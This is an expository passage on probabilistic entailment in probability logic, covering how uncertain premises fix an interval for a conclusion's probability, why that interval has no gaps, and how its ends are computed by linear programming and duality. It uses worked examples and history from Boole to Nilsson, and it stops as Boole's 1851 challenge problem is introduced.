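# Probabilistic Entailment: What the Probabilities of Premises Imply About the Probability of a Conclusion

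## What does it mean for uncertain premises to entail a conclusion?

Probabilistic entailment relates the stated probabilities of some sentences to the probabilities that a further sentence can then have. It belongs to probability logic, which combines deductive logic with probability theory, and it extends the ordinary idea of a conclusion following from premises to uncertain premises. George Boole worked on the problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical Origins and Interpretations of Probabilistic Inductive Logic* credits Boole's *The Laws of Thought* (1854) as the first extended treatment of probability as an explicit part of logic. The logician Theodore Hailperin revived the problem from 1965 on. In *Probabilistic Logic* (1986), Nils Nilsson brought it to artificial intelligence and called it "probabilistic entailment". Nilsson had in mind expert systems, programs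 that stored specialists' rules of thumb. Both the rules and the data that users typed in were uncertain, and many of these programs handled the uncertainty with ad hoc techniques that had little theory behind them.

In ordinary logic, premises either entail a conclusion or they don't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004), they do when the conclusion is true in every logically possible state of affairs in which the premises are true. For example, "it will rain tonight" and "if it rains tonight, the street will flood" entail that the street will flood. But suppose that rain has a probability of only 0.7, and the if-sentence a probability of 0.8. Ordinary logic tells us that the street will flood if both premises are true, but we can't be sure that they are, so we need to ask how probable the flood is.

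### Worlds, models and the definition

Nilsson's answer starts from possible worlds. A possible world is one logically consistent way of making each sentence under discussion true or false, so all the ways the night might go that agree about the rain and the flood count as a single world. With L sentences there are at most 2^L possible worlds, and usually fewer, because some combinations of true and false are contradictory. To find the consistent combinations, Nilsson builds a tree, taking the sentences one at a time, branching on true and false, and closing off a branch as soon as its assignments contradict each other.

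Since nobody knows which world is the actual one, a model assigns each world a probability. These probabilities are nonnegative and add up to 1. The probability of a sentence in a model is the total probability of the worlds where the sentence is true.

A premise is a sentence with a stipulated probability, and the target is the sentence whose probability is in question. Nilsson described the entailment of a target from premises as a calculation that finds world probabilities that reproduce the premises' probabilities, then adds up the probabilities of the worlds where the target is true. The first step usually has many solutions, so the calculation usually gives bounds rather than a single number. *Convergent Deduction for Probabilistic Logic* (Haddawy and Frisch, 1987) restated the definition without the calculation. It defines the probabilistic entailment of the target from the premises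 as the range of probabilities the target has across all models that give the premises their stipulated probabilities.

The restatement is more useful because it defines what follows from the premises independently of any method for computing it. A proposed rule of inference is sound if and only if the interval it produces always contains every value the target can have in a model of the premises.

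Haddawy and Frisch also let a premise state an interval, such as "the probability of rain is between 0.6 and 0.7". The definition of entailment stays the same, but more models satisfy the premise. Conclusions are also intervals. Many intervals are correct for a given target, and the interval from 0 to 1 always is, so the entailed interval is the smallest correct one, which is the most informative.

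*Probabilistic Logics and Probabilistic Networks* (Haenni, Romeijn and colleagues, 2008) calls this way of reading premises the "standard semantics" and notes that it leaves open what probabilities are. The 0.7 for rain, for example, can be a frequency in weather records or one person's degree of belief.

### Rain and a flooded street

A stands for "it rains tonight" and B for "the street floods". The sentence "if it rains tonight, the street floods" is the material conditional A→B, which is false only when A is true and B is false. It is therefore true on any dry night, whether or not the street floods. The premises are P(A) = 0.7 and P(A→B) = 0.8, and the conclusion is B.

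The three sentences A, A→B and B have eight combinations of true and false. Four of these are contradictory; for instance, A and A→B cannot both be true while B is false. The other four are the possible worlds. The last two columns of the table show two different models of the premises.

| World | A (rain) | A→B | B (flood) | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | 0.5 | 0.5 |
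| 2 | true | false | false | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | false | true | true | 0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | false | true | false | 0.3 | 0 |

Both models fit the premises' probabilities. Rain is true in worlds 1 and 2, whose probabilities add up to 0.7 in both models. The conditional is true in worlds 1, 3 and 4, whose probabilities add up to 0.8 in both. The target B is true in worlds 1 and 3, so its probability is 0.5 in the first model and 0.8 in the second.

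The conditional fails only in world 2, so world 2 must have probability 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Rain has probability 0.7, which leaves 0.5 for world 1. The two dry worlds together have the remaining 0.3, and neither premise constrains how it is split between them. The probability of B is 0.5 plus whatever part of the 0.3 goes to world 3. In the first model the street never floods on a dry night, so B has probability 0.5. In the second it floods on every dry night, so B has probability 0.8. The 0.3 can be split in any proportion, so the entailed interval for B contains every value from 0.5 to 0.8.

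Nilsson writes all the sums as one matrix equation, Π = VP. The matrix V contains the truth values from the table, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has one row for each sentence and one column for each world. P is the column of world probabilities, and Π is the resulting column of sentence probabilities. For the first model, with the sentences in the order A, A→B, B, Π is (0.7, 0.8, 0.5).

The premises give no reason to prefer 0.56, the product of 0.7 and 0.8, to other values in the interval, such as 0.55 or 0.75. The product would be the probability of rain and flood together if 0.8 were the probability of a flood given rain. Here 0.8 is instead the probability of the material conditional, so rain and flood together have probability 0.5 in every model.

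### When every probability is 0 or 1

A generalisation of logic should agree with ordinary logic when nothing is uncertain, and Nilsson designed his definition to do so. If every premise has probability 1, any world where a premise is false must have probability 0, so the worlds where all the premises are true have a total probability of 1. A premise with probability 0 can be treated the same way, since its negation has probability 1. If the premises are consistent, there are three possible outcomes for the conclusion.

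If A and A→B each have probability 1, only world 1 remains, and B, which follows from them in ordinary logic, has probability 1. If A has probability 1 and A→B has probability 0, only world 2 remains. These premises refute B, so B has probability 0. If we drop the premise about rain, A, and keep A→B at 1, worlds 1, 3 and 4 remain. B is true in worlds 1 and 3 and false in world 4. The probability can be placed entirely on world 1, entirely on world 4, or divided among the three worlds in any way, so the entailed interval for B runs from 0 to 1. This full range is the probabilistic way of saying that the premises do not decide whether B is true. It differs from a probability of 0.5, which would be a definite conclusion.

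The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) describes classical logic as a special case of probability logic, in the sense that an ordinary assignment of true and false is a degenerate probability function, one whose only values are 0 and 1.

Other logicians keep entailment all-or-nothing but define it in terms of probability. Hugues Leblanc counts an argument as valid if its conclusion has probability 1 whenever all its premises do. Ernest Adams sets a stronger condition, that sufficiently high premise probabilities must guarantee a conclusion probability as close to 1 as anyone likes. *Logic and Probability* reports that both definitions pick out exactly the arguments that are valid in classical propositional logic. *On probability and logic* (2016) instead requires a conclusion to have probability at least q when its hypotheses have probability at least p,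 and its main result is that this relation also coincides with classical entailment.

So the yes-or-no question brings back the old answer, at least in propositional logic. Probability adds something only when we ask how probable the conclusion is. Haenni and colleagues also give a practical reason for asking this. Someone with a problem to solve usually has a conclusion in mind but rarely a particular set of probabilities to test it against, so they need to find that set.

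### Inductive support is a different relation

Some philosophers use "probabilistic entailment" for a different relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's appendix on the history of inductive logic uses the term for partial entailment, in which premises D support a conclusion C to degree r when the conditional probability P(C|D), the probability of C and D together divided by that of D, equals r. John Maynard Keynes and Rudolf Carnap developed logics of this kind. Their subject is inductive logic, which Eagle (2025) describes in *Probability and Inductive Logic* as a framework for representing evidential support.

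A stock example shows how much probabilistic entailment differs from inductive support. The premises are that the first swan someone saw was white, that the second was white, and so on up to the thousandth, and the conclusion is that all swans are white. Even if every premise has probability 1, the conclusion could be true or false, so its entailed interval runs from 0 to 1. A million white swans would give the same interval, whereas an inductive logician wants a number that rises as more white swans are observed.

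To get such a number, the inductive logician has to choose one probability function, including how probable the hypothesis was before any swan was observed. Carnap hoped to derive these prior probabilities from the logical form of the sentences. According to the encyclopedia's appendix, it is now widely accepted that logical form alone cannot determine them. Probabilistic entailment avoids the choice by admitting every probability function that fits the premises, but as a result it provides no way to learn from observed swans what other swans are like.

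Probabilistic entailment and evidential support also respond differently to new information. Nilsson points out that probabilistic entailment is monotonic. A further premise can rule out models but never add any, so the range for the target either stays the same or narrows within its old bounds. If the street-flooding example gains the premise that a flood without rain has probability 0.05, the interval for B shrinks from between 0.5 and 0.8 to the single value 0.55. Evidential support is not monotonic, since new evidence can undo the support that earlier evidence gave. *Logic and Probability* reports that the dominant view places probability logic entirely within deductive logic. The definition supports this view, since the conclusion is uncertain only because the premises are uncertain or leave its probability undetermined.

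### Probabilities are not truth values

Nilsson's vocabulary can cause a second confusion, between probabilities and truth values. *Probabilistic Logic* describes a logic with truth values between 0 and 1 and uses "the probability of S" and "the truth value of S" interchangeably. Hans Reichenbach and Leblanc had also treated probabilities as generalised truth values. Alfred Tarski and Adams rejected the idea, and their objection is hard to answer. In a truth-functional logic, the values of A and B fix the value of "A and B", but the probabilities of A and B do not generally fix the probability of "A and B".

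P(A and B) is not a function of P(A) and P(B). Suppose A is "a fair coin lands heads", which has probability 0.5, and B is one of three statements that also have probability 0.5. If B is the same statement as A, then P(A and B) is 0.5. If B is "the coin lands tails", it is 0. If B is "a second, independent coin lands heads", it is 0.25.

Unlike probability, fuzzy logic, which deals with vague statements such as "Petr is young", has the functional property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* lists three prominent rules for "and": take the smaller of the two degrees of truth, multiply them, or add them and subtract 1, with a minimum of 0. For two sentences of degree 0.5, the rules yield 0.5, 0.25 and 0. If these degrees are read as probabilities, each rule gives the right answer for one of the coin cases and the wrong answer for the other two. Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera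 (2021), in *Notes to Fuzzy Logic*, conclude that degrees of truth cannot be probabilities, because the probability of sun at noon and rain at midnight depends on more than the two separate probabilities.

Nilsson's definition does not need that vocabulary. Every sentence is either true or false in each world, and it gets a value between 0 and 1 only when we add up the probabilities of the worlds where it is true. *Probabilistic Extension of Neuro-Symbolic AGI Robots based on Belnap's Typed Intensional FOL* (2026) interprets Nilsson as giving each sentence two separate values, a probability and a classical truth value in each world. Gillett, Scherl and Shafer (2006), in *A Probabilistic Logic Based on the Acceptability of Gambles*, describe the logics of Nilsson and of Frisch and Haddawy as having two layers, an ordinary logic and, above it, statements about how probable the ordinary sentences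 are.

Haddawy and Frisch make the upper layer explicit. A statement such as "the probability of A is 0.7" is either true or false in each model, and a set of such statements entails another when every model that satisfies the set also satisfies the other statement. This is the classical definition of entailment, with models in place of worlds. In this sense, the two premises about rain and flooding entail with certainty that the probability of B is at least 0.5 and at most 0.8.

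## Why do the premises fix a range and not a number?

Premises usually fix only a range for the conclusion's probability because they give too few equations to determine the probability of each world. An atomic sentence, such as "it rains tonight", contains no smaller sentences and can be true or false, so n atomic sentences give up to 2^n worlds, each with an unknown probability. Each premise with a single stated probability gives one equation, and the requirement that the world probabilities add up to 1 gives another. So m such premises give m + 1 equations for up to 2^n unknowns.

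The rain example has two atomic sentences and two premises, so there are four unknowns and three equations. If p1 to p4 are the probabilities of the four worlds in the earlier table, the equations are:

- p1 + p2 + p3 + p4 = 1
- p1 + p2 = 0.7 (rain)
- p1 + p3 + p4 = 0.8 (the conditional)

The equations fix p1 at 0.5 and p2 at 0.2 but give only the sum of p3 and p4, which is 0.3. The equations alone would allow any value of p3, even −5, if p4 were 5.3. But probabilities can't be negative, so p3 must be between 0 and 0.3, and P(B), which is 0.5 + p3, must be between 0.5 and 0.8.

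The shortage of equations grows quickly. Ten atomic sentences can have 1,024 worlds, and twenty premises about them give only 21 equations.

Bruno de Finetti, who developed the theory of probabilities as betting prices, warned against treating such a range as a new kind of probability. *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011) reports his view that the starting data fail to single out one value for the event's probability, but the probability is not indeterminate. De Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage compared the situation to knowing only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle. If these are 5 and 4, the area is between about 7.8 and 9.2. Every such triangle has a definite area, but we can't work it out without the third side.

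### Why the range has no gaps

The possible values of P(B) form an interval. The counting alone doesn't prove this, because several solutions could still allow P(B) to be 0.5 or 0.8 but never 0.6. A short argument about mixing models rules out such gaps.

Any mixture of two models of the premises, M and N, is also a model of the premises. For a number t between 0 and 1, the mixture gives each world (1 − t) times its probability in M plus t times its probability in N. These values are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the mixture is a probability distribution. It also satisfies the premises. For example, if rain has probability 0.7 in both M and N, its probability in the mixture is (1 − t) × 0.7 + t × 0.7, which is 0.7.

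If the target has probability x in M and y in N, it has probability (1 − t)x + ty in the mixture. As t goes from 0 to 1, this probability changes linearly from x to y and passes through every value in between. For example, mixing two parts of the first model in the earlier table with one part of the second gives worlds 1 to 4 probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, so P(B) = 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

The range also includes its endpoints. A model is a finite list of numbers between 0 and 1, so the set of models is bounded. The set is closed because the limit of any convergent sequence of models satisfies the same equations and has no negative entries, so it is a model too. The target's probability is a sum of some of the world probabilities, so it is a continuous function of the model. If the premises have at least one model, this function reaches a smallest and a largest value because the set of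 models is closed and bounded, and the target's possible values therefore form a closed interval. If the premises have no model, there are no possible values.

De Finetti proved this result and named it the "Fundamental Theorem of Probability". Mundici's *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates* (2021) gives a compact modern proof. It starts from the set of all probability distributions over the worlds. This set is a simplex, which is a triangle for three worlds, a tetrahedron for four, and a higher-dimensional counterpart for more. Each premise cuts the simplex with a hyperplane, giving a flat slice with one dimension fewer. The distributions that lie on every slice form a closed, connected set, so the target's possible probabilities form a closed interval.

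Haddawy and Frisch (1987) proved a weaker theorem, that there is a smallest interval containing all the target's values. Their proof needs only the fact that any bounded, nonempty set of real numbers has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound, so the theorem would hold even if the target's only possible values were 0.2 and 0.8. The mixing argument adds that the target attains every value inside the interval. In *Anytime Deduction for Probabilistic Logic*, Frisch and Haddawy (1992) proved the stronger result that the attained values form a closed interval.

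Their theorem also covers premises that restrict a probability to a closed interval. The mixing argument works for these because a mixture of two numbers between 0.6 and 0.7 is also between 0.6 and 0.7. However, a premise with a strict inequality can exclude an endpoint from the range. If the premise is that P(A) is greater than 0.5, P(A) can be as close to 0.5 as we like but not equal to it. Frisch and Haddawy point out that the premise that P(A|B) is between 0 and 1 can also exclude an endpoint, even though every conditional probability is between 0 and 1. If we count this premise as false whenever P(B) is 0, it entails that P(B) is above 0, so the range for P(B) excludes 0. They avoid this by counting the premise as true when P(B) is 0.

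The argument also requires mixtures in any proportion, which are not always available. *Towards Statistical Reasoning in Description Logics over Finite Domains (Full Version)* (2017) deals with proportions in finite populations, such as the share of a group's members who have some property. These are always ratios of whole numbers, so none can be exactly √0.5. The paper therefore proves the slightly weaker result that finite populations can come arbitrarily close to any value between the bounds.

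### Worlds as the corners of a solid

Nilsson represents the problem geometrically. The rain example has three axes, one each for P(A), P(A→B) and P(B), and each world is a point whose coordinates are the truth values of the three sentences in that world. World 1 is at (1, 1, 1), world 2 at (1, 0, 0), world 3 at (0, 1, 1) and world 4 at (0, 1, 0). These are four of the eight corners of a cube. The other four are contradictory combinations of truth values.

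The sentence probabilities in any model are a weighted average of the four points, with the world probabilities as weights. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the points, the smallest solid that contains them and has no dents or holes. Here it is a tetrahedron. A combination of probabilities for the three sentences is consistent if and only if it lies in the tetrahedron.

The premises fix the first two coordinates at 0.7 and 0.8 and leave the third free, which gives a line parallel to the P(B) axis. The line enters the tetrahedron where P(B) is 0.5 and leaves where P(B) is 0.8. These two points correspond to the first and second models in the earlier table. The range has no gaps because a straight line cannot re-enter a convex solid after leaving it.

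The two faces that the line crosses give Nilsson's general bounds for this pattern of premises:

P(A) + P(A→B) − 1 ≤ P(B) ≤ P(A→B)

The upper bound exceeds the lower by 1 − P(A), the probability of a dry night, because the conditional does not constrain the probability of flooding on a dry night. If rain were certain, the two bounds would be equal.

A solid with more corners can leave a wider range for the target, even when the premises are similar. Nilsson's second example has premises of the form "some street gets rain" and "every street that gets rain floods", and the target is "some street floods". It has five consistent worlds. If the premises again have probabilities 0.7 and 0.8, the target's probability lies between 0.5 and 1. The upper end is now 1 because one street can get rain without flooding, which makes the second premise false, while another street floods. Nilsson observes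 that these bounds widen markedly as the premises become less certain.

### When the range is a point, and when it is everything

The premises determine the target's probability exactly in what Nilsson calls "degenerate cases". To see when this happens, we can write each sentence as a row of truth values, with one value per world, and include a sentence that is true in every world and so has probability 1.

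| Sentence | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A→B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If we add the rows for "A or B" and A→B and subtract the row of 1s, we get the row for B. The probabilities satisfy the same equation in every model, so P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A→B) − 1. If P(A or B) is 0.75 and P(A→B) is 0.8, then P(B) is 0.55. More generally, the target has a single possible probability whenever its row is a linear combination of the premises' rows and the row of 1s, which means we can get it by multiplying those rows by constants and adding the results.

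There are still only three equations for four unknowns here. The premises fix P(B) but not the world probabilities, and P(A) can be anything from 0.2 to 0.75. Whether a target has a single probability or a range therefore depends on how its row relates to the premises' rows, and can't be determined just by counting equations.

Extreme premise probabilities can fix the target's probability even without such an identity. If P(A) is 1 and P(A→B) is 0.8, P(B) must be 0.8, although B's row is not a linear combination of the rows for A, A→B and the sentence that is always true. This is because the dry worlds have probability 0 in every model, and B and A→B have the same truth values in the two rainy worlds. In general, the target's probability is fixed exactly when its row is a linear combination of the others after we delete every world that has probability 0 in all models. If it isn't, we can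 mix models until all the remaining worlds have positive probability, then shift a little probability among them so that the target's probability changes but the premises' probabilities don't. Mundici notes that de Finetti also gave a necessary and sufficient condition for the interval to be a single point.

At the other extreme, the range is all of [0, 1] if and only if one model gives the target probability 0 and another gives it probability 1. When the premises are certain, this means they are consistent with both the target and its negation. Uncertain premises can be just as uninformative, even when they mention the target. Suppose P(A) is 0.5, and the probability that A and B are both true or both false is also 0.5. If world 1 has probability q, the equations give world 3 probability q as well and worlds 2 and 4 probability 0.5 − q each. P(B) is then 2q. Since q can be anything from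 0 to 0.5, P(B) can be anything from 0 to 1.

### Why the premises have to be linear

The mixing argument requires every premise to be linear, meaning that it sets a weighted sum of world probabilities equal to a constant or bounds that sum by a constant. Premises about single probabilities always have this form. The independence condition, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), is not linear because it multiplies unknowns.

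Suppose P(A and B) is 0.16 and P(A or B) is 0.84. Then A and B are both true with probability 0.16 and both false with probability 0.16. The remaining 0.68 belongs to the two worlds where exactly one is true, and the premises allow any split between them. P(A) can therefore be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.84.

Adding the premise that A and B are independent leaves only two possible values for P(A). P(A) + P(B) always equals P(A and B) + P(A or B), which is 1 here, and independence makes P(A) × P(B) equal to P(A and B), which is 0.16. If a is the probability of A, then a(1 − a) = 0.16, so a is either 0.2 or 0.8. The smallest interval containing both values runs from 0.2 to 0.8, but the premises rule out every probability strictly between them.

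Mixing fails because A and B can be independent in two models but not in a mixture of them. An equal mixture of the two models above gives A and B probability 0.5 each, so P(A and B) would have to be 0.25 for independence, but it is still 0.16. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already used independence to show that a natural condition on probabilities can violate convexity. In Cozman's version, from *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence*, two events are independent in each of two distributions, and both have probability 1/3 in one and 2/3 in the other. In the equal mixture each has probability 1/2, but they occur together with probability 5/18, where independence would require 1/4.

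An "either-or" premise can have the same effect without any multiplication. In *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013) describe a die whose maker has shifted 1/12 of probability either from the two to the one or from the one to the two. The probability of a one is therefore 3/12 or 1/12. The premise excludes a fair die, even though its probability of a one, 1/6, is halfway between those values.

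A nonlinear premise does not always leave gaps in the range, though. In an example from *Logical Credal Networks* (2021), independence puts the probability that exactly one of two sentences is true between 0.42 and 0.58. Two independent sentences would give these bounds if each could have any probability from 0.3 to 0.7. Every value between the bounds would then be possible, because the two probabilities can vary continuously.

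One response to the gaps is to fill them by adding all the mixtures to the set of models. Cozman reports the philosopher Isaac Levi's point that expected values depend only on the convex hull. Adding the mixtures therefore doesn't change the ends of the range, so it does no harm if only the ends matter. But Kyburg and Pittarelli show that betting on a mixture can lose money. In their example, an agent knows that two tosses of a coin are independent and that the probability of heads is between 0.1 and 0.5. The agent mixes the two extreme cases equally, which gives two heads a probability of 0.13 and heads followed by tails a probability of 0.17. The agent should then consider it fair to buy a ticket for $13 that pays $100 on two heads, and to sell a ticket for $25.50 that pays $150 on heads followed by tails. If the true probability of heads is 0.1 or 0.5, the agent breaks even on average.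 At every value in between, the agent loses on average, and at 0.3 the expected loss is $10 for each pair of bets.

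## How are the two ends of the range calculated?

The ends of the entailed interval are the smallest and largest probabilities that any model of the premises gives the target. We can calculate them in four steps:

1. List the possible worlds and give each one an unknown probability.
2. For each premise, write an equation that sets the total probability of the worlds where its sentence is true equal to the stated probability.
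3. Add an equation that makes the world probabilities sum to 1, and require each of them to be at least 0.
4. Find the smallest and largest values that the target's probability can have under these conditions.

In the rain example, the last step is to find the smallest and largest values of p1 + p3 that the three equations allow, which are 0.5 and 0.8, as before.

Each of these two problems is a linear program, which minimizes or maximizes a weighted sum of unknowns under linear equations and inequalities. Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra (2026), in *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard*, picture the worlds as the cells of a Venn diagram. Each premise then fixes the total probability of some cells, and the target is the total probability of another set of cells.

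Van der Gaag, in *Partially Specified Probability Measures in Expert Systems*, works through a case with three atomic sentences, here called F, G and H, and so eight worlds. The premises are:

- P(F and G) = 0.23
- P(F→H) = 0.62
- P(G) = 0.43
- P(G and not H) = 0.18

To find the probability of H, there are five equations in eight unknowns, so three unknowns are free. Choosing values for those three determines the rest, and van der Gaag's first choice gives P(H) = 0.37. Other choices fit the premises equally well, and linear programming gives a range for P(H) from 0.25 to 0.62. Van der Gaag therefore judges the single solution too unreliable for an expert system.

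The usual way to solve a linear program is the simplex method, which George Dantzig developed. The models of the premises form a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners, and a weighted sum always reaches its largest value at a corner. The method starts at any corner, moves to a neighbouring corner where the sum is larger, and stops when no neighbour has a larger sum. Because the solid has no dents, a corner that is at least as good as all its neighbours is the best overall. In the rain example, the solid is a line segment whose two ends are the two models in the earlier table.

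We need only one of the two kinds of search if we run it on both the target and its negation. The largest probability of a flood is 1 minus the smallest probability of no flood, which is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. But the ends of the ranges for different targets usually come from different models, so we can't combine them as if they came from one. For example, the largest probability is 0.8 for "the street floods" and 0.5 for "the street doesn't flood". These add up to 1.3, while the two probabilities in any single model add up to 1.

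### The program in matrix form

Nilsson's matrix V had one row of truth values for each sentence, including the target. If we take out the target's row and call it b, and call the remaining matrix W, the program is:

minimise or maximise bP
subject to WP = π, 1P = 1 and P ≥ 0

Here P is the column of world probabilities, π is the column of the premises' stated probabilities, and the 1 in "1P" is a row of 1s. In the rain example, b is (1, 0, 1, 0), the rows of W are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 1), and π is (0.7, 0.8).

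When premises give intervals instead of exact probabilities, the program uses l ≤ WP ≤ u in place of WP = π, where l and u are the columns of lower and upper limits. *Probabilistic Satisfiability with Imprecise Probabilities* (Hansen, Jaumard and colleagues, 1999) credits this extension to Hailperin and says that it makes the problem only marginally more complex. For example, if rain has a probability between 0.6 and 0.7 and the conditional has a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, the probability of a flood can be anything from 0.4 to 0.9.

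Premises can also compare two probabilities without giving either a number. Suppose we keep the exact values 0.7 and 0.8 and add that a flood is no more probable than rain. This adds the inequality p1 + p3 ≤ p1 + p2 and shrinks the interval for B to between 0.5 and 0.7. A strict comparison, such as "rain is more probable than a flood", needs one more step, because linear programs allow only "at most" and "at least". Hansen and colleagues add an unknown margin t, require the first probability to exceed the second by at least t, and make t as large as possible. The strict premise is satisfiable if the largest t is above 0, and in this example it is 0.2.

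### Weights that prove a bound

A single model is enough to show that a probability is possible. For example, the first model in the earlier table shows that P(B) can be 0.5. To show that P(B) can't be 0.4, we need an argument that covers every model.

We can get one by treating each sentence as a number, 1 where it is true and 0 where it is false, and comparing B with simple combinations of the premises in each world:

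| World | A + (A→B) − 1 | B | A→B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the second column is at most B, and B is at most the last column. Probabilities are never negative, so these inequalities still hold after we multiply each row by the probability of its world and add up the rows. The sums are P(A) + P(A→B) − 1, P(B) and P(A→B). So P(B) is at least 0.7 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.5 and at most 0.8 in every model of the premises.

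The same argument works for any premises. We give each premise a weight, which may be negative, and choose a constant. If the weighted sum of the premises plus the constant is at most the target in every world, then replacing each premise with its stated probability gives a lower bound on the target's probability. If the total is at least the target in every world, the same replacement gives an upper bound. Poorly chosen weights that meet one of these conditions still give a correct but loose bound. For instance, halving everything in the second column gives a lower bound of only 0.25.

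Finding the weights that give the best bound is also a linear program, called the dual of the original one. The duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that, when the premises are consistent, the best lower bound from weights equals the conclusion's smallest probability in any model, and the best upper bound equals its largest.

Nilsson's tetrahedron shows why, because every world lies on or above the face where the line for the premises enters. The equation of that face therefore gives a weighted sum that is at most the target in every world. In the rain example, that face passes through worlds 1, 2 and 4.

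The weights serve as a certificate because anyone can use them to check the bound without repeating the search that found it. In the rain example, checking each end takes four comparisons and one sum. If a model also reaches the bound, the bound is exactly the end of the range.

The certificate also shows that a model reaches the end exactly when it gives probability 0 to every world where the weighted sum differs from the target. In the table, the only such world is world 3 for the lower end and world 4 for the upper end.

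Certificates can be short even when the list of worlds is long. In van der Gaag's example, H is true whenever G is true and "G and not H" is false, so P(H) is at least 0.43 − 0.18 = 0.25. F→H is true whenever H is, so P(H) is at most 0.62. The premise about "F and G" has weight 0 in both certificates, so both bounds would be correct whatever its probability, although a different value might allow tighter ones.

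The lower bound for H gives P(G and not H) a negative weight, which matters if the premises' probabilities are given as intervals. For a lower bound, we use the lower limit of each premise with a positive weight and the upper limit of each premise with a negative weight. If P(G and not H) were between 0.1 and 0.18, we would still subtract 0.18.

Sometimes we can guess the certificates and skip the search. In *Polynomially computable sharp probability bounds*, Boros gives a problem of Boole's about three events. The probability that exactly two of them happen is 1/3. The probability that both or neither of the first two happen is 1/2. The probability that the first two both happen, or the third happens, is 5/6. How probable is it that at most one happens?

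If the 5/6 sentence is false, the third event doesn't happen and at least one of the first two doesn't either, so at most one event happens. This gives a lower bound of 1/6. "At most one" and "exactly two" can't both be true, which gives an upper bound of 2/3. These bounds are the best possible because two probability assignments satisfy the premises and reach them. Both give probability 1/3 to the first and third events happening without the second, and 1/6 to the first happening alone. If the remaining 1/2 goes to all three events happening, the target has probability 1/6. If it goes to the third happening alone, the target has probability 2/3.

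In a large problem, it can be hard even to check that an inequality holds in every world, so Boros considers only weights from families that are easy to check. The resulting bounds are always correct but may be wider than the entailed interval.

Weights also have a meaning in de Finetti's betting terms. Suppose a bookmaker buys and sells tickets that pay $1 if a sentence is true, at $0.70 for rain, $0.80 for the conditional and $0.45 for a flood. A customer who sells the bookmaker one rain ticket and one conditional ticket, and buys one flood ticket, starts $1.05 ahead. By the first inequality in the table, the customer will owe at most $1 more on the two tickets sold than the flood ticket pays, so the customer gains at least $0.05 whether or not it rains or floods. De Finetti called prices coherent if they never allow a sure loss like the bookmaker's. Hansen and colleagues explain that prices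 are coherent exactly when the equations for the world probabilities have a solution with no negative values.

### From Boole's elimination to Hailperin's theorem

Boole had a method for finding such bounds in 1854, long before linear programming existed. It works with letters, so it produces general formulas, and it removes the unknown world probabilities one by one. For the rain example, we can write r for P(A), c for P(A→B) and f for P(B). The equations then give:

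- p1 = r + c − 1
- p2 = 1 − c
- p3 = f − (r + c − 1)
- p4 = c − f

None of these can be negative. From p3 we get f ≥ r + c − 1, and from p4 we get f ≤ c, which are the bounds we proved using the weights. The other two inequalities don't involve f. They require c to be at most 1 and r + c to be at least 1, and the premises have no model unless both hold. Boole called such requirements "conditions of possible experience".

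Here the equations determine every unknown once we know r, c and f. In larger problems some unknowns are left over, and we have to eliminate them from inequalities. To remove an unknown, we pair every inequality that bounds it from below with every inequality that bounds it from above. For example, if p must be at least f − 0.3 and at most 0.2, then f − 0.3 can be at most 0.2, which no longer involves p. Ten lower bounds and ten upper bounds produce a hundred new inequalities, so the list can grow quickly. This procedure is now called Fourier–Motzkin elimination, and Hansen and colleagues describe Boole's method as close to it.

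Hailperin turned the problem into a linear program in 1965. According to Hansen and colleagues, Adams and Levine obtained the same program in 1975, Bruno and Gilio in 1980, and Nilsson in 1986. They likely rediscovered it in part because few people read Boole on probability. Van der Gaag quotes Hailperin's remark that Boole's ideas were "simply by-passed by the history of the subject". The later authors also had different purposes. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Adams and Levine wanted to know how uncertain the conclusion of a valid argument can be, given the uncertainty of its premises.

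Hailperin also proved that the best lower bound is always the largest of a finite list of linear expressions in the premises' probabilities, and that the best upper bound is the smallest of another such list. Both bounds are therefore piecewise linear, so a graph of either one against a single premise's probability is made up of straight segments joined end to end.

This follows from the dual program, in which the allowed weights depend only on the truth values in each world. These weights form a solid with finitely many corners, which stays the same when the premises' probabilities change. The best weights are always at one of the corners, and each corner gives one linear expression in those probabilities. In the rain example, the lower bound is the larger of r + c − 1 and 0, and the upper bound is c. *Boole's Conditions of Possible Experience and Reasoning under Uncertainty* (1992) enumerates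 these corners to produce the formulas for both ends, and derives Boole's conditions of possible experience in a similar way.

The weights at the best corner are also the slopes of the current segment. When P(A) rises from 0.7 to 0.71, the lower end for B rises by 0.01, because A has weight 1 in the certificate for the lower end. The upper end does not change. Once we have the formulas, we can find the range for new probabilities without solving another program. Hansen and colleagues therefore describe the approach as "automated theorem-proving in the theory of probabilities". Conditional premises need different treatment because their probabilities appear in the conditions on the weights.

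### Boole's challenge problem

In 1851 Boole published a problem to test whether the accepted methods of probability were adequate. In the problem, an event can happen only if at least one of several causes is present. For each cause, we know how probable the cause is and how probable the event is when that cause is present. How probable is the event?

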